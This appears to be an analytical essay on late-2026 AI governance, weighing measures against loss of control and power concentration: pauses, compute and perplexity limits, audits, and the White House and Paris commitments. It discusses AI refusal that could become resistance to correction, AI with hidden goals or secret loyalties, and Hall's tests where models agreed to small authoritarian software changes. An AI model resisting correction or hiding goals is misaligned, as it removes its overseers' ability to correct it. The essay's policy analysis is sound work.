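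Barak's example of an AI Snowden is a better argument against AI that acts on its own than against AI that refuses. A soldier or a drone can refuse to fire on a crowd without leaking anything. His point about context is stronger, because a plotter could divide a coup into hundreds of tasks that each look harmless. In Hall's tests, leading models resisted direct requests to help with authoritarian projects but usually agreed to make small changes to software with the same purpose.

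Oversight also depends on someone acting on what the monitors find. If a president's AI army obeys every order, even a perfect report to the courts may change nothing. AI refusal could help here, but AI that decides which orders are legitimate might also resist people who are trying to correct it, so a measure against human takeover could make loss of control more likely. Anthropic tries to limit this danger by asking Claude to generally prioritize not undermining appropriate human oversight (*Claude's new constitution*, 2026). An AI could openly decline an order and still let people retrain it or shut it down. But a coup leader could then retrain it too, unless other people also had to approve the change. AI refusal is therefore most useful alongside the kind of outside oversight that Barak wants.

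### A halt to superintelligence

Halting the development of superintelligence would avoid many of these problems, at least for a while. Barak points out that "pausing AI" could mean stopping any combination of training new models, improving existing ones, doing research, and serving customers. He thinks the most compelling reason to pause is that safety research could catch up. He is less sure that society would use the time well. Governments reacted quickly to COVID-19 but slowly to climate change, and AI might be more like climate change.

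A pause might even intensify some kinds of competition. If companies stopped training new models but kept selling old ones, they might fight harder for customers before the pause ended. Governments might race to get as close as possible to whatever limit they had agreed. Governments would also need a way to catch cheats, who could disguise the training of a new model as the ordinary use of an old one. Barak compares the advantage a pause could give today's leading companies to the one the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty gave countries that already had nuclear weapons.

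The details of a pause could therefore determine who gains power from it. A government that banned public releases but allowed secret research would take AI away from ordinary people while a few insiders continued to improve it. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, instead suggest limiting the compute that companies use to make AI more capable, but exempting some safety work and outsiders' access to models, partly because outside access spreads power and information.

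For example, say a developer uses 60 percent of its compute to improve its models, 30 percent to serve customers and 10 percent for safety research. If a law cut the first share to 20 percent, the developer could double the other two. It would be difficult to decide which work belongs in which category. Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies relabel their projects, and would rather restrict some harmless work than let dangerous work through.

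### Does safety require concentration?

Most measures can affect each risk in either direction.

| Measure | Loss of control | Power concentration |
|---|---|---|
| One national or international project | **Lower:** fewer developers race. **Higher:** nobody else can contain a failure. | **Lower:** outsiders have only one leadership to watch. **Higher:** its leaders have no equals. |
| Restricted access | **Lower:** fewer people can unleash dangerous AI. **Higher:** fewer people notice its faults. | **Lower:** plotters outside the trusted group lose access. **Higher:** insiders gain an advantage over everyone else. |
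| Open weights | **Lower:** independent researchers can study the models. **Higher:** nobody can recall them. | **Lower:** no company can cut users off. **Higher:** plotters can remove the safeguards. |
| Government oversight | **Lower:** inspectors can delay an unsafe launch. **Higher:** bad rules create false confidence. | **Lower:** executives find it harder to plot. **Higher:** officials gain power over AI. |
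| Alignment audits | **Lower:** auditors may find an AI's hidden goals. **Higher:** a missed goal creates false confidence. | **Lower:** auditors may find secret loyalties. **Higher:** a would-be ruler learns which AI will obey. |
| Transparency and whistleblower protection | **Lower:** outsiders hear about failures. **Higher:** rivals learn how to go faster. | **Lower:** plotters find it harder to hide. **Higher:** publicity may give them ideas. |
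| A halt to superintelligence | **Lower:** safety research can catch up. **Higher:** developers may rush to the limit or continue in secret. | **Lower:** nobody gains a decisive lead. **Higher:** today's leaders may keep their position. |

The claim that safety requires concentrating power fits a single AI project and restricted access fairly well, although even these can make loss of control more likely. Independent audits, transparency and whistleblower protection don't fit it, since they should usually reduce both risks. These measures require enough authority to make developers cooperate, but several bodies can share it.

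### The proposals of late 2026

By autumn 2026, AI companies were publicly discussing both risks. Kanchwala reports in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* that Altman warned against losing control of powerful AI and against concentrating it in a few hands. Altman supported independent auditors and shared standards.

On November 30, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in the company's *People must remain in control of the future*. They called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit. This would be a conditional halt rather than a merger. OpenAI also credits commercial competition with helping to prevent power concentration.

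Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had suggested basing the limits partly on how well a model predicts text after its first stage of training. Researchers measure this with *loss*, the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. They often convert it into *perplexity*:

perplexity = e^loss

If a model gives every correct next word a probability of one eighth, its perplexity is 8. A better model that gives each a probability of one sixth has a perplexity of 6. Developers might agree, for instance, not to build a model with a perplexity below 6 until they can monitor their AI well enough.

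Anthropic's chief science officer replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he argued that loss misses much of what makes models capable, because it ignores the later stage of reinforcement learning, when they learn to write code and solve scientific problems. He also thought developers could easily game the measure, and that a limit on loss would push them towards more reinforcement learning. A company could stop the first stage of training just above the limit, then use reinforcement learning to make its model far more capable.

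A good limit on how intelligent AI may become, set for all developers, could reduce both risks. If the leading developer were six months ahead and had to wait six months at the limit, its rivals could catch up. But the limit would do little to restrict who commands AI, and a president with a large army of obedient robots might not need superintelligence to stage a coup. OpenAI's proposal would therefore probably do more to prevent loss of control than to prevent power concentration.

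The White House commitment of September 29 relies mainly on outside audits, which a committee of each company's board would read. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment, and to give staff enough authority to stop the models from hacking other systems.

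This could help a company detect AI with goals of its own, or an engineer who had tampered with a model. It offers much less protection against a chief executive who dominates the board. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports, and the commitment has no announced means of enforcement. It also does nothing to stop a president from acquiring AI that obeys only the president.

Londono (2026) welcomes the commitment in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path towards self-regulation, though one that leaves some questions open. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center disagrees, arguing in NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that only legal liability, regulation and an end to the race can reduce the danger. According to its text, the commitment's steps might later become law, but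 Duball reports that Trump continues to oppose federal legislation.

Scribner, Mills and Curi (2026) report in *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* that Trump expected the companies to be "policing each other". Rivals have the expertise and a motive to expose one another's failures, but they also share an interest in rules that suit large companies. According to Görgen, the standards body that three of the companies plan to launch by early 2027 would help define how companies report incidents. If the same firms write the rules and judge their own compliance, safety could improve while those firms gain power.

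The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, signed on November 9, involves governments more directly. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate" (The Next Web, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth*, 2026). Shared alerts could help with both risks, because a company would find it harder to hide a failure from every government at once. With shared alerts, Australia might have heard about the Medicare break-in sooner. But the signatories set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.
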